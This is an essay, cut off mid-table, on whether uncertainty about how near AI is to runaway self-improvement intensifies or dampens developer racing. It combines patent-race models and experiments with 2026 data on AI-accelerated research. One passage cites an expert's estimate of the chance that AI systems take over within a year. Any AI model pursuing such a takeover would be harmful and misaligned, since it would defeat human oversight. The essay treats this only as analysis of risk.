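# Does uncertainty about how close AI is to runaway self-improvement intensify or dampen racing?

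## What AI developers do not know, and how a race is modelled

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes better AI systems, so that each advance helps produce the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task would also outdo people at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the present debate to that passage. The AI company Anthropic uses the term more narrowly in *When AI builds itself*, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The company says it has not reached that point and does not consider it inevitable.

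AI developers, and the states behind them, compete to build more capable systems without knowing how much more progress would make self-improvement run away. The threshold is the capability level beyond which this would happen, and nearness is how much progress a developer still needs to reach it. Theorists disagree about whether this uncertainty makes developers race harder or ease off.

Suppose that an improvement worth one unit of progress helps researchers find a further *k* units, which help them find *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*), so at *k* = 0.5 one unit leads to two in total and progress then levels off. At *k* = 1 each round yields as much as the last, and above 1 each yields more. The threshold for runaway self-improvement is the capability level at which *k* passes 1. AI can therefore speed up research a good deal and still be below the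 threshold. It might never reach it if the remaining discoveries become harder more quickly than AI systems get better at finding them.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes a popular picture in which AI becomes godlike almost immediately after reaching a certain level. Whether that can happen depends on a second quantity, the time one round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that capability can shoot towards infinity at a finite date only if this "generation time" falls rapidly towards zero. If each round doubles capability and the rounds take six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many fit into a year. If they instead take six months divided by the number of the round (six, three, two, one and a half), growth still outpaces any exponential, but capability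 remains finite at every date.

The prize for crossing first comes from the speed-up. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the strong form of the feedback, in which a developer with a fixed pool of chips makes something like ten years of progress in six months. A leader that crossed six months before its rival would then be about ten years ahead, measured at the old pace, when the rival crossed. It is uncertain whether the leader could turn that gap into profit or power, and the gap would close if the rival stole the leader's model. Simple race models leave all this out and treat the prize as a fixed sum that only the first developer collects.

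### Why informed people disagree about nearness

The most direct evidence on the speed-up comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmark tests have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

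That estimate is softer than the interval suggests. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. Outsiders must also take part of the conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Even full access leaves room for argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's early-warning line for automated research.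 (That line is a trigger in company policy and has no fixed relation to the threshold of runaway growth.)

Figures from OpenAI show that AI helps with some research tasks much more than others. OpenAI (2026) estimates in *Research acceleration* that in October 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves, completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. This unevenness matters for *k*. If AI did half of a project's work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the project would finish only twice as fast, however good the AI became at its half.

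Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks the threshold may be very near. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow", and puts the risk that AI systems take over in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Because the first estimate assumes that developers stay on their current path, it does not predict whether they will.

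Ramez Naam, a science-fiction author and technology forecaster, made the sceptical case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He calculates that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In the simple series above, that corresponds to a *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, so one unit of progress grows to between 1.11 and 1.25 units and stops. He argues that new ideas keep getting harder to find, that holding the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that progress shows no runaway acceleration. He adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

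METR's report, which came out some weeks later, weakens the last of those arguments. Naam had little chance of seeing the acceleration from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a pace that has barely changed apart from one jump, and that only the data on unreleased models rule this out. But a doubled pace is some way from a runaway. If AI supplies 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 units of progress without it in the time it now makes 1.9. Putting those figures through the same series gives a very crude estimate for *k* of about 0.4, which is higher than Naam's range but well short of 1.

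A snapshot like this leaves out how *k* will change as the AI improves, which is the main point of dispute. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that the strong feedback loop takes hold within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, on the same podcast, gives more than 50%. Erdil doubts whether the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzled out. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year, though much of what it learned about bottlenecks is redacted.

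Past data will not soon settle how close AI is to runaway self-improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but several different curves fit each measure well and imply different growth rates. Kwa (2026), at METR, inferred from an eightfold rise in merged code per contributor that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but reported that some colleagues disagreed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities become harder to measure as they grow.

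### The simplest race

Economists worked out the standard model of such a contest for firms chasing a patent. Two developers each choose a level of effort, and effort sets a hazard rate *h*: the chance of a breakthrough in the next short period, given that none has come yet. A hazard rate of 0.2 a year means a chance of roughly 1.7% in the coming month. The first to succeed takes a prize *V* and the other gets nothing. Effort costs (*c*/2)*h*² a year, so doubling the hazard rate quadruples the bill. With a discount rate *r*, which makes later money worth less, developer *i* facing developer *j* expects

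$$W_i=\frac{h_iV-\tfrac{c}{2}h_i^2}{r+h_i+h_j}$$

The numerator is expected winnings per year minus spending per year. The denominator grows when either developer is likely to end the race soon or when the future counts for less, and a larger denominator means the yearly net amount counts for fewer years.

Let the prize be 100, *c* be 375 and *r* be 0.1. Each developer's best response to a rival's hazard rate of 0.20 is also 0.20, so these choices form an equilibrium. Each developer spends 7.5 a year, the first breakthrough comes after 2.5 years on average, and each developer's position is worth 25. A developer with no rival would choose about 0.15. If the two could bind themselves to the rates that maximised their combined value, each would choose about 0.12, the average wait would lengthen to about four years, and each position would be worth a little over 27. The agreement would not hold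 without enforcement, because a developer whose rival stuck to 0.12 would gain by raising its own rate to 0.19.

The developers in this model learn nothing as the race goes on. A given level of effort produces the same hazard rate in the fifth year as in the first, both developers know that the prize is attainable, and each knows what the other is doing. They are uncertain only about who will succeed first and when, which depends partly on chance.

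### Four unknowns under one name

Real developers are ignorant of a good deal more, and writers on AI races often put all of it under the single word "uncertainty".

AI developers do not know how capable AI must be before runaway self-improvement begins. That threshold could be one more generation of models away, or ten. If it is the same for every developer, a laggard can learn from the leader's experience, because if the leader has reached some level and nothing has happened, the threshold must be higher. If each developer's success instead depends on a separate lucky draw, the laggard cannot infer this from the leader's failures.

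Whether a threshold exists at all is a separate question from where it lies. If *k* never passes 1, spending on speed still produces better AI systems, but no amount of spending can win the prize. Naam's position mostly concerns the possibility that no threshold exists, at least for the kind of AI research now under way, while the forecasters who argue over 2027 or 2029 disagree about where the threshold lies.

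Even a developer that knew exactly where the threshold lies might not know whether its competitor is a month or a year from it. Companies keep their strongest models internal for some time before release, and the Anthropic redactions were an attempt to keep this kind of knowledge from competitors.

Disclosure or espionage can reveal where a rival stands, and years of research without a breakthrough provide some evidence about whether the threshold exists and how far off it is. But no amount of information removes luck, which gives the weaker side a chance of winning. In the basic model, a developer with a hazard rate of 0.1 against a rival's 0.2 still wins one race in three.

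A fair test of how uncertainty affects racing has to widen the spread of possible distances to the threshold while keeping the average the same. Suppose a laboratory director switches from Naam's view to Christiano's and doubles the research budget. The director now thinks the threshold is closer, and that alone could explain the spending. The right comparison is between a director who is sure the threshold is four years of progress away and one who thinks two years and six years are equally likely.

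The result also depends on which average the modeller holds fixed. A hazard rate known to be 0.2 a year implies an average wait of five years. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, its average is still 0.2, but the implied waits are ten years and three and a third, which average about 6.7. A modeller who compares these two cases has increased the expected wait as well as the uncertainty, and may attribute to uncertainty an effect that the longer wait produced.

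"Racing" can mean spending more on speed, cutting safety work to go faster, or carrying on when stopping was possible. The *h* in the formula covers only the first. A developer that moves staff from safety to capabilities without changing its budget is racing in the second sense, but spending figures would not show this. A developer that holds its budget and safety work steady may still be racing in the third sense, even if it publicly calls for restraint. Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to slow down in the same weeks that METR was measuring the doubled pace. The basic model also leaves out breakthroughs that harm the winner along with everyone else, which models of shared catastrophe include.

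### The two predictions

One prediction is that not knowing where the threshold is makes developers speed up. If it might be close, the next few months might decide the contest, and a developer who is slightly behind when a rival crosses loses everything. Waiting for better information is dangerous, because the first clear evidence of the threshold's location may be that a rival has crossed it. Acting early to keep a rival from taking the prize first is called pre-emption. The possibility that the threshold is far away does little to restrain developers, since they can slow down later but may be unable to catch up if they wait. The more uncertain developers are, the more probability they give to the threshold being very close, and they act on that possibility.

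The opposite prediction is that uncertainty dampens racing. The first reason is discouragement. If the threshold might be close, a developer who is well behind may have no time to catch up, so it has little reason to fund a race it will probably lose. It cuts its effort or quits, and a leader with no close rival can slow down too. The second reason is pessimistic learning. Developers who are unsure whether a breakthrough is possible lower their estimate of its likelihood with each year of research that fails to produce one, and as the estimate falls, they become willing to spend less. Developers who were certain that a breakthrough was possible would have no such reason to cut their spending.

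## Why developers who are close together may speed up

The case for acting early is strongest when the threshold for runaway self-improvement lies at the same capability level for every developer. If capability is measured in months of progress at the normal pace, suppose the leader is at level 100 and the laggard is at level 99. The leader has already passed through the levels the laggard will cover in the coming month without finding the threshold, so the laggard cannot win during that month. The leader is reaching new levels and could cross the threshold at any moment. A 1% lead in capability is therefore enough to give the leader some chance of winning today while the laggard has none.

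In this section, racing means spending more on speed. The examples also assume that no developer gains by waiting, which is false if reaching runaway self-improvement could also harm the developer who gets there first.

### A laggard one month behind

Suppose the leader moves at the normal speed whatever the laggard does, and both know that the threshold is 20 months ahead of the leader. The laggard, one month behind, must make 21 months of progress in 20 months. It can tie by moving 5% faster than normal, and win by moving slightly faster than that. Being behind before month 20 doesn't hurt the laggard, because only the order at month 20 counts.

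Now suppose that nobody knows where the threshold is, and that the leader has a 5% chance of crossing it in each month of new progress. The average wait is still 20 months. (A constant 5% also means that developers never grow more pessimistic, which keeps learning out of the example.) A laggard running 5% faster still needs 20 months to draw level, and the chance that the leader crosses first is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In general, a laggard that starts *g* months behind and runs faster by a fraction *s* catches up after *g*/*s* months, and it gets there in time with probability

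$$P=0.95^{\,g/s}$$

| Laggard's extra speed | Chance of losing before catching up, 1 month behind | Chance of losing before catching up, 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | over 99% |
| 10% | 40% | over 99% |
| 25% | 19% | 91% |
| 50% | 10% | 71% |
| 100% | 5% | 46% |

How much the laggard speeds up depends on what extra speed costs. Suppose the prize is worth 100, doubling the normal speed costs an extra 20 a month, and the extra cost rises with the square of the extra speed, so that running 50% faster costs an extra 5 a month. A laggard that knows the threshold is 20 months off runs 5% faster, spends about 1 in total and wins. A laggard facing the 5% monthly risk does best, among steady speeds, by running about 48% faster until it has caught up. It spends about 9 on average and wins nine times in ten, so uncertainty leaves it worse off even though it runs much faster.

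Milder uncertainty has a similar but smaller effect. If the threshold is equally likely to be 10 or 30 months away, a laggard that runs 3.3% faster catches up only at month 30, so it loses if the threshold is at month 10. Running 10% faster lets it catch up in time in either case, so it prepares for the nearer date, even though this costs 2 in total rather than less than 1.

Uncertainty increases speed much less when the gap is 12 months. Even at double speed, the laggard needs a year to draw level and has a 46% chance of losing before then. At the prices above, the chase is not worth starting whether or not the laggard knows the threshold's location. If speed costs a quarter as much, a laggard that knows the location runs 60% faster and keeps 64 of the prize after paying for the speed. A laggard that doesn't know it runs about 70% faster, but its expected profit is under 14. Uncertainty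 therefore still adds a little speed, but it removes so much of the expected profit that a modest fixed cost of staying in the race would make the laggard quit.

### When the leader responds

A real leader would not hold its speed fixed. Suppose the laggard is one month behind and runs at 1.5 times the normal speed. If the leader speeds up from 1 to 1.25, the laggard needs four months to catch up instead of two, and the leader makes five months' worth of progress at normal speed in that time. The leader's chance of crossing the threshold before being caught rises from 10% to 23%. If the leader also speeds up to 1.5, the gap never closes. Only the ratio of the two speeds affects who wins, so each developer can offset the other's extra spending with more of its own.

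A simple contest shows where this stops. Suppose two developers are so close that the lead is open again every month, and each one's chance of being in front equals its share of their combined spending that month. Whoever is in front explores the next stretch of new ground and has a 5% chance of collecting the prize of 100, so being in front for one month is worth 5. If the leader spends 0.2, the laggard's best reply is to spend 0.8. The leader's best reply to 0.8 is 1.2, the laggard's best reply to that is almost 1.25, and both settle at 1.25. Each then has an even chance of being in front, just as it would if both had spent 0.2.

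If both developers knew that the threshold was exactly 20 months away, they would spend nothing on position for 19 months and then 25 each in the last month. Under uncertainty, each spends 1.25 a month for an average of 20 months, which also comes to 25. In this contest, uncertainty makes them race earlier but does not increase their total spending. The total rises if moving faster costs more, as it did for the laggard that spent 9 instead of 1. The two cases differ less if an early lead tends to last, because developers who know the date then also have reason to compete early.

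The contest also assumes that the laggard always has some chance of getting in front. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that without that chance, the laggard may not compete at all. In the paper's first model, a firm's chance of discovery depends on its accumulated experience, and the race is profitable for one firm but not for two. If the firm with the head start can always stay ahead, its rival drops out at once, even when the head start is tiny and the rival could still have made the discovery first by luck. Competition returns when the firm that is behind can become the favourite, either by completing an intermediate step first or because the leader sees its progress only after a delay. Both can happen in AI research, because results arrive unpredictably and companies hide their strongest models.

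### What removes the effect

The argument fails if each developer's success depends on a separate random draw. Suppose each has a 5% chance of succeeding each month, whatever the other has found. A developer one month behind is then as likely to win as the leader, so spending money to close the gap doesn't improve its chances. Rivalry still raises effort, as it did in the simplest model, but by the same amount whether the developers are a day or a year apart.

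Most real cases lie somewhere between a common threshold and separate draws. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis, covers the range with one formula. If firm *i* researches at speed *x*ᵢ, its chance of being first is

$$\frac{x_i^{\,p}}{\sum_j x_j^{\,p}}$$

At *p* = 1 the draws are separate, and as *p* grows they approach a common threshold. If one of two firms is 10% faster, it wins 52% of the time at *p* = 1, 72% at *p* = 10, and always when the threshold is fully common. A little extra speed therefore raises a firm's chance of winning by more when the draws are correlated. If two firms commit their budgets at the start for a prize of 100, with costs that rise with the square of speed and no discounting, each spends 12.5 at *p* = 1 and 25 at *p* = 2.

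This result does not always hold. When firms duplicate each other's search, the breakthrough takes longer on average at any given level of effort. That discourages firms that discount the future or have to pay for research until someone succeeds. In Vickers's model with running costs and no discounting, more correlation still raises effort when there are two firms. With five, each firm's effort falls at first as correlation increases, and begins to rise only when *p* passes about 1.6. He also finds that if firms can enter freely, more correlation leaves fewer firms in the race, each working harder. AI developers train similar systems on similar hardware and hire one another's staff, so their thresholds are probably closer to common than to separate, but this is a guess.

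Fast copying also weakens the effect, because developers compete for the difference between winning and losing. If the loser can copy the winner's system quickly enough to end up with 80 against the winner's 100, leading for a month is worth 5% of 20, or 1. Each developer in the monthly contest then spends 0.25 instead of 1.25. A small prize weakens the effect in the same way. If the self-improvement loop fizzles out soon after the crossing, a leader that was a month ahead stays about a month ahead and gains little from having been first.

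### Luck and closeness in the standard model

The best-known model of effort in a close race is in Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). They wanted to combine luck in research with competitors' reactions to each other during the race, which most earlier models had treated separately. They conclude that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows.

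Vickers's thesis contains an early version with the mathematics worked out. In the model, research proceeds in stages, and a developer's effort is its hazard rate for completing the next stage. The cost per period is half the square of effort, and developers do not discount the future. Each developer then chooses an effort equal to how much completing one more stage would raise the value of its position.

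In the simpler of two models, a tug-of-war, the first developer to get a certain number of stages ahead wins the prize. If each developer's effort is 100 when they are level, then at one stage apart the leader still works at 100 and the laggard at 50. At two stages apart, the leader works at 50 and the laggard at 12.5. The leader is twice as likely as the laggard to complete the next stage when it is one stage ahead, and four times as likely when it is two ahead. As the gap grows, both eventually reduce their effort because the next stage matters less. It adds little for a leader that has almost won, and it leaves most of the gap in place for a distant laggard.

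The other model is closer to a patent race because the winner is the first to complete a fixed number of stages. The efforts below are Vickers's solution for a race with three stages and a prize of 100.

| Stages left (leader, laggard) | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 2, 3 | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| 1, 3 | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| 2, 2 | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| 1, 2 | 38 | 25 | 63 |
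| 1, 1 | 67 | 67 | 133 |

A developer one stage from the prize has an effort level of 67 if its rival is level with it and 17 if its rival is two stages behind. Being near the finish also raises effort, but mostly when the rivals are close together.

In these models, both developers know how many stages remain, but neither knows how long the next one will take. A developer that is behind can catch up by luck, which keeps both of them racing. The models therefore support the claim that developers try harder when they are close together. They do not test whether developers race harder when they do not know how many stages remain, so the argument for that still rests on the common threshold.

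Whether close rivals speed up depends on how past research affects the chance of discovery. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, assumes that past research keeps adding to that chance, so a firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off and still be likely to win. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, and total spending is not always highest when the firms are level. Doraszelski points to the race to sequence the human genome, in which the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace after Celera entered in 1998. Celera, which had started behind, completed a draft in 2000. Both sides sped up when the race became close, as the pre-emption argument predicts, but being behind did not make Celera work less.

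### Laboratory tests

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers race model in an experiment where people invested over several periods to win a money prize. The results gave the model only limited support. Tied competitors invested more near the end, but investment generally rose with progress, so this may have had little to do with the tie. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way the model predicted, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly.

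The results of a later experiment, reported in Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), were much closer to its theory's predictions. In the experiment, 94 people played 470 two-person races. The first player to collect 16 points of knowledge won 20 units of laboratory money, worth five Canadian dollars, and ties split the prize. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8, and gained that many points. If both invested, each received a bonus point. Some pairs started level and others started two or four points apart. The theory predicts that level players will both choose 2, and that once the gap reaches two points, the follower will stop investing and the leader will choose 1.

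Tied players averaged 1.65 in long races and 1.76 in short ones, compared with 1.47 and 1.54 for leaders and 0.84 and 0.96 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Close races were also the most wasteful. In long races, pairs that started level lost 27% of their potential combined earnings, compared with 14% for pairs that started four points apart.

Players also kept competing at wider gaps than the theory predicts. At a gap of two points, where the follower should have stopped, followers chose the highest effort 61% of the time and leaders 73% of the time. At four points, followers chose the highest effort 31% of the time and no effort 53% of the time. People thus seem to race hard over a wider range of gaps than they would if they calculated exactly, though the range is still limited.

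The two experiments disagree about whether leaders work harder than followers, and a difference in the rules may explain why. In Kassab and Xie's races, progress was certain and visible to both players, so a follower two points behind could tell they would lose if the leader kept going. Zizzo's races included luck, which makes them more like AI research and gives a follower more reason to continue. The finding that tied players work harder is better supported. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008), which studied races with luck and a series of prizes, also found that investment was highest when rivals were close, although small changes in the rules changed people's choices far less than the theory predicted. In an experiment by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, reviewed in *Laboratory experiments in innovation research* (Brüggemann and Bizer, 2016), competition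 raised investment by firms that were level and lowered it among those that were behind.

In the patent-race experiments of Zizzo and Kassab and Xie, the players knew where the finish line was. A follower in the 2025 experiment who was two points behind with ten to go faced no risk of the leader winning in the next round. That risk motivates the laggard in the common-threshold example. The experiments are therefore evidence about how people react to a close rival, but not about how they would react to a hidden threshold.

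Kassab and Xie come closest to varying nearness when they compare races that start 16 points from the finish with races that start 8 points from it. Average effort was higher in the shorter races (1.34 against 1.19). Among tied players, however, the difference appeared only in sessions where the short races came second (1.85 against 1.63), so practice may account for it. Even a clear result would only have shown how people respond to a finish they know is closer, because the comparison changes the average distance and not the uncertainty about it.

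## Why a developer who falls behind may give up

A laggard has the most reason to give up when nothing in the race is random or hidden. The leader can then match every move the laggard makes, so the laggard can never catch up and quits, however small the gap. With no rival left, the leader can return to the cheapest pace of development.

Fudenberg and colleagues reach this result as the limiting case of a race in which each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. Suppose the prize is 100, and in each period a developer can stand still at no cost, advance one step at a cost of 4, or advance two steps at a cost of 12. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Neither developer sees the other's choice until the period ends.

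A developer with four steps left and no rival advances slowly and spends 16 to win a prize worth 100, for a net gain of 84. If two developers each have four steps left, both sprint. Each spends 24 for an even chance of the prize, so its position is worth 26. A developer two steps behind quits, because it would still be one step behind even if it sprinted while the leader advanced slowly.

When the laggard is only one step behind, the delay starts to help it. It can draw level by sprinting in a period when the leader goes slowly, so the leader cannot safely relax, and both have to make their choices unpredictable. With three steps left for the leader and four for the laggard, the leader sprints 68% of the time, while the laggard sprints 9% of the time and otherwise quits. The laggard's position is worth nothing on average, compared with 26 if the two were level.

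Halving the delay halves the largest gap at which the trailing developer will still compete. With no delay, developers compete only when they are level. A larger prize makes close contests last longer, but it does not bring back a developer that is two steps behind, and secrecy does more to keep that developer in the race.

### How luck keeps a laggard in the race

One might expect luck to have the same effect as secrecy, but it depends on where the luck comes in. In the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, discovery is random, yet a rival with slightly less experience still quits a race that is profitable for only one firm. The firm with more experience is the first to reach the point where it would profit from staying whatever its rival did. From then on nothing can drive it out, and the rival faces a loss. The rival can foresee this, so it leaves at the start. (If the prize were big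 enough for both to profit, neither would have to leave.)

The result changes when luck can alter who is ahead. Suppose a developer must make a preliminary breakthrough before it can work on the final one, and its hazard rate for each is 0.2 per year. The prize is 100, the discount rate is 0.1, and research costs 3.2 a year in the first stage and 14 in the second. Being alone in the second stage is then worth 20, and sharing it with a rival is worth 12. A developer still in the first stage after its rival has moved on expects to gain 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 a year, less than the 3.2 it pays, so it quits. Before either has moved on, each expects to gain 0.2 × 20 = 4 a year, because its rival would quit after falling behind. This exceeds the 3.2 cost, so both race until one makes the preliminary breakthrough, even though they could not both profit from racing to the end.

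Lippman and McCardle (1987), in *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, model a race between two firms in which spending raises a firm's experience by an unpredictable amount. If the firms are identical, the leader never drops out, and the follower drops out only after falling significantly behind. If they differ in efficiency or in how much they value the invention, the leader may quit. A well-funded latecomer could therefore push out an AI developer that started ahead of it.

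### Gambling before quitting

In these models, a laggard can benefit from luck but cannot choose to take more risk. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023), named after the long, desperate throw that a losing team makes at the end of an American football game, adds that choice. Two competitors pay a running cost while they stay in the race. Each can use a safe method, which advances at a steady pace, or a risky one, whose progress varies at random. Only the current leader can succeed, and its hazard rate is constant. This is close to the common-threshold example, in which the laggard covers only ground that the leader has already searched.

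The laggard never works on steadily in this model. If both used the safe method, the gap would stay the same and the laggard would pay to lose. It therefore gambles as soon as it falls behind, even if the risky method is slower on average, and quits once the gap is too large. When the risky method is as fast on average as the safe one, Liu's equations put the quitting point at a gap of

$$g^*=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(r+h)}}\;\operatorname{arccosh}\!\left(\frac{\phi+\sqrt{\phi^2+8}}{4}\right),\qquad \phi=\frac{hV}{c}$$

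Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a month's progress under the risky method, *r* the discount rate, *h* the leader's hazard rate, *V* the prize and *c* the running cost. The ratio *φ* compares what a leader can expect to win each month with what it pays.

Suppose the prize is 100, the hazard rate is 5% a month and the running cost is 1 a month, with no discounting. If a month of risky work produces one month of progress on average, with a standard deviation of one month, the laggard gambles until it is 5.2 months behind and then quits. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the quitting point to 10.4 months, while a standard deviation near zero makes the laggard quit almost at once. The average pace is the same in all three cases, so the added uncertainty alone keeps the laggard racing for longer. The laggard also prefers a poor gamble to none, and will still gamble until it is about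 three months behind if the risky method makes only half as much progress on average.

The leader usually has no reason to gamble, because it has a lead to protect. It gambles throughout the race if the risky method is clearly faster on average, by more than about 10% with these numbers. If the method's advantage is smaller, the leader plays safe while the race is close and gambles when the laggard is about to quit, because a good result would remove the rival for good and a bad one would still leave the leader well in front. With a method that is 5% faster, it starts gambling once the laggard is within about two months of quitting.

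These examples concern uncertainty about how fast research will go. Uncertainty about when the leader will reach the threshold has a less consistent effect. Suppose that neither developer quits, that whoever is behind gambles, and that the standard deviation is again one month. If both know that the race ends in exactly 20 months, a developer one month behind has a 41% chance of being in front at the end. If the race instead has a 5% chance of ending each month, which gives the same average wait, the developer's chance falls to 36%. For a developer 12 months behind, the chance rises from 0.4% with the known date to 1.1% with the unknown one. Not knowing the date hurts a developer close behind because the race may end before it has had time to catch up, but helps one far behind because only an unusually long race gives it a chance. Even so, a 1.1% chance at a prize of 100 is worth less than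 20 months of research costs, so the gain would not keep the developer that is far behind in the race.

### If losing is worse than getting nothing

The discussion so far assumes that a loser loses only what it spent. But a state might also expect to be subordinate to whoever wins, and a company might expect to lose its existing business. If quitting early does not avoid such a loss, then in Liu's model the loss has exactly the same effect as increasing the prize by that amount, because winning both brings the prize and averts the loss.

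Liu considers a payment to the loser as well, but it goes only to a competitor that is still in the race when the winner succeeds. The same equations cover payments and losses of either kind. With the numbers above, they give these quitting points:

| What the loser gets | Gap at which the laggard quits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 months |
| A payment of 10, even if it quit earlier | 4.9 months |
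| A payment of 10, only if it is still racing | 7.0 months |
| A loss of 100, even if it quit earlier | 7.3 months |
| A loss of 900, even if it quit earlier | 12.4 months |
| A loss of 100, only if it is still racing | 2.1 months |

Fear of subordination keeps a laggard in the race longer, but raising the stakes tenfold adds only about seven months. The laggard's chance of catching up before the leader succeeds falls by 27% with each further month of delay, so the stakes have to grow very quickly to offset a widening gap. By contrast, a threat that applies only to developers still racing makes the laggard quit early. Quitting is also more attractive if it makes the leader slow down, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' model, because that postpones the loss.

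A modest reward for staying in the race can keep a laggard from quitting as effectively as a large threat. If a loser that is still racing receives 20, a 5% chance of collecting it each month is worth 1, which covers the monthly running cost, so the laggard never quits. An AI developer that can cover its costs by selling the second-best model is in a similar position.

### When the follower works harder than the leader

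Doraszelski reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about followers by changing what knowledge does. In that model, a firm's hazard rate is

$$h=a\,u+b\,z^{\psi}$$

where *u* is its current effort, *z* is the knowledge it has built up, and *a*, *b* and *ψ* are constants. A follower's knowledge counts even though the leader has more, so the follower can win without drawing level first.

When *ψ* is 1, each unit of knowledge adds equally to the hazard rate, and the follower always spends more than the leader, which can ease off. In one example, a follower that starts with no knowledge steadily narrows the gap with a leader that starts with a large stock of it, but wins only 28% of the time.

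The result is less reliable when *ψ* is 2 and knowledge brings increasing returns, as it might if research speeds up further research. A follower that knows little then often spends less than the leader at first, and tries to catch up only after building some knowledge. Doraszelski solved the model for several hundred parameter combinations with increasing returns. The follower outspent the leader at every stage in only 13% of them, although the knowledge gap always narrowed in 68%.

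A follower may even speed up because the leader has pulled further ahead. The leader's progress means the race will probably end sooner, so the follower expects to sustain any given rate of spending for less time, and a short, expensive burst becomes worthwhile. This happens only if the follower already knows enough to have a real chance of winning, and it is more likely when the prize is large. In one comparison, a firm facing a small prize cut its spending as its rival advanced, while a firm facing a prize a hundred times larger raised its spending.

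Whether an AI laggard behaves like Doraszelski's follower or Liu's depends on what triggers runaway self-improvement. If the trigger is an idea that any well-informed lab might have, the laggard's knowledge already gives it a chance. But if the trigger is a level of capability that the leader will reach first, that knowledge is of little use until the laggard catches up.

Doraszelski cites industry studies in which trailing firms did try to catch up. Khanna (1995) found this among makers of high-end computers, and Lerner (1997) found that disk-drive makers behind the industry leader were more likely to innovate. These firms could still sell products after losing a round, and another round usually followed. The studies are therefore weak evidence about a race that would end once one developer reached runaway self-improvement.

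### What extra rivals did in software contests

A developer's chance of winning shrinks not only when it falls behind but also when more rivals enter, which is easier to study. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Elite programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and the company divided them into virtual rooms, nearly all with 15 to 20 people. Competitors in different rooms worked on the same problems but mainly competed for rank and prizes within their own room. Some rooms were smaller than others, largely by chance, because some people who registered did not show up. The sample covers 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of a room and a problem.

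After the researchers adjusted for differences in the problems and in competitors' skills, each extra competitor lowered the average score by 4.6 points, or about 1.6% of the mean score of 283. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower it by about 8%. High scorers were affected more, with a drop of 9.4 points at the 90th percentile and 1.7 at the median. The researchers interpret the lower scores as reduced effort, which they could not observe directly. Few competitors can have been responding to money alone, since only about a third of the contests had cash prizes and the effect was just as large in the rest.

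Uncertainty about how to solve the problem made the discouragement much weaker. Boudreau and colleagues separated problems of one standard type, such as geometry or sorting, from problems that combined several types and had no standard solution.

| Change in points per extra competitor | One standard type | Several types combined |
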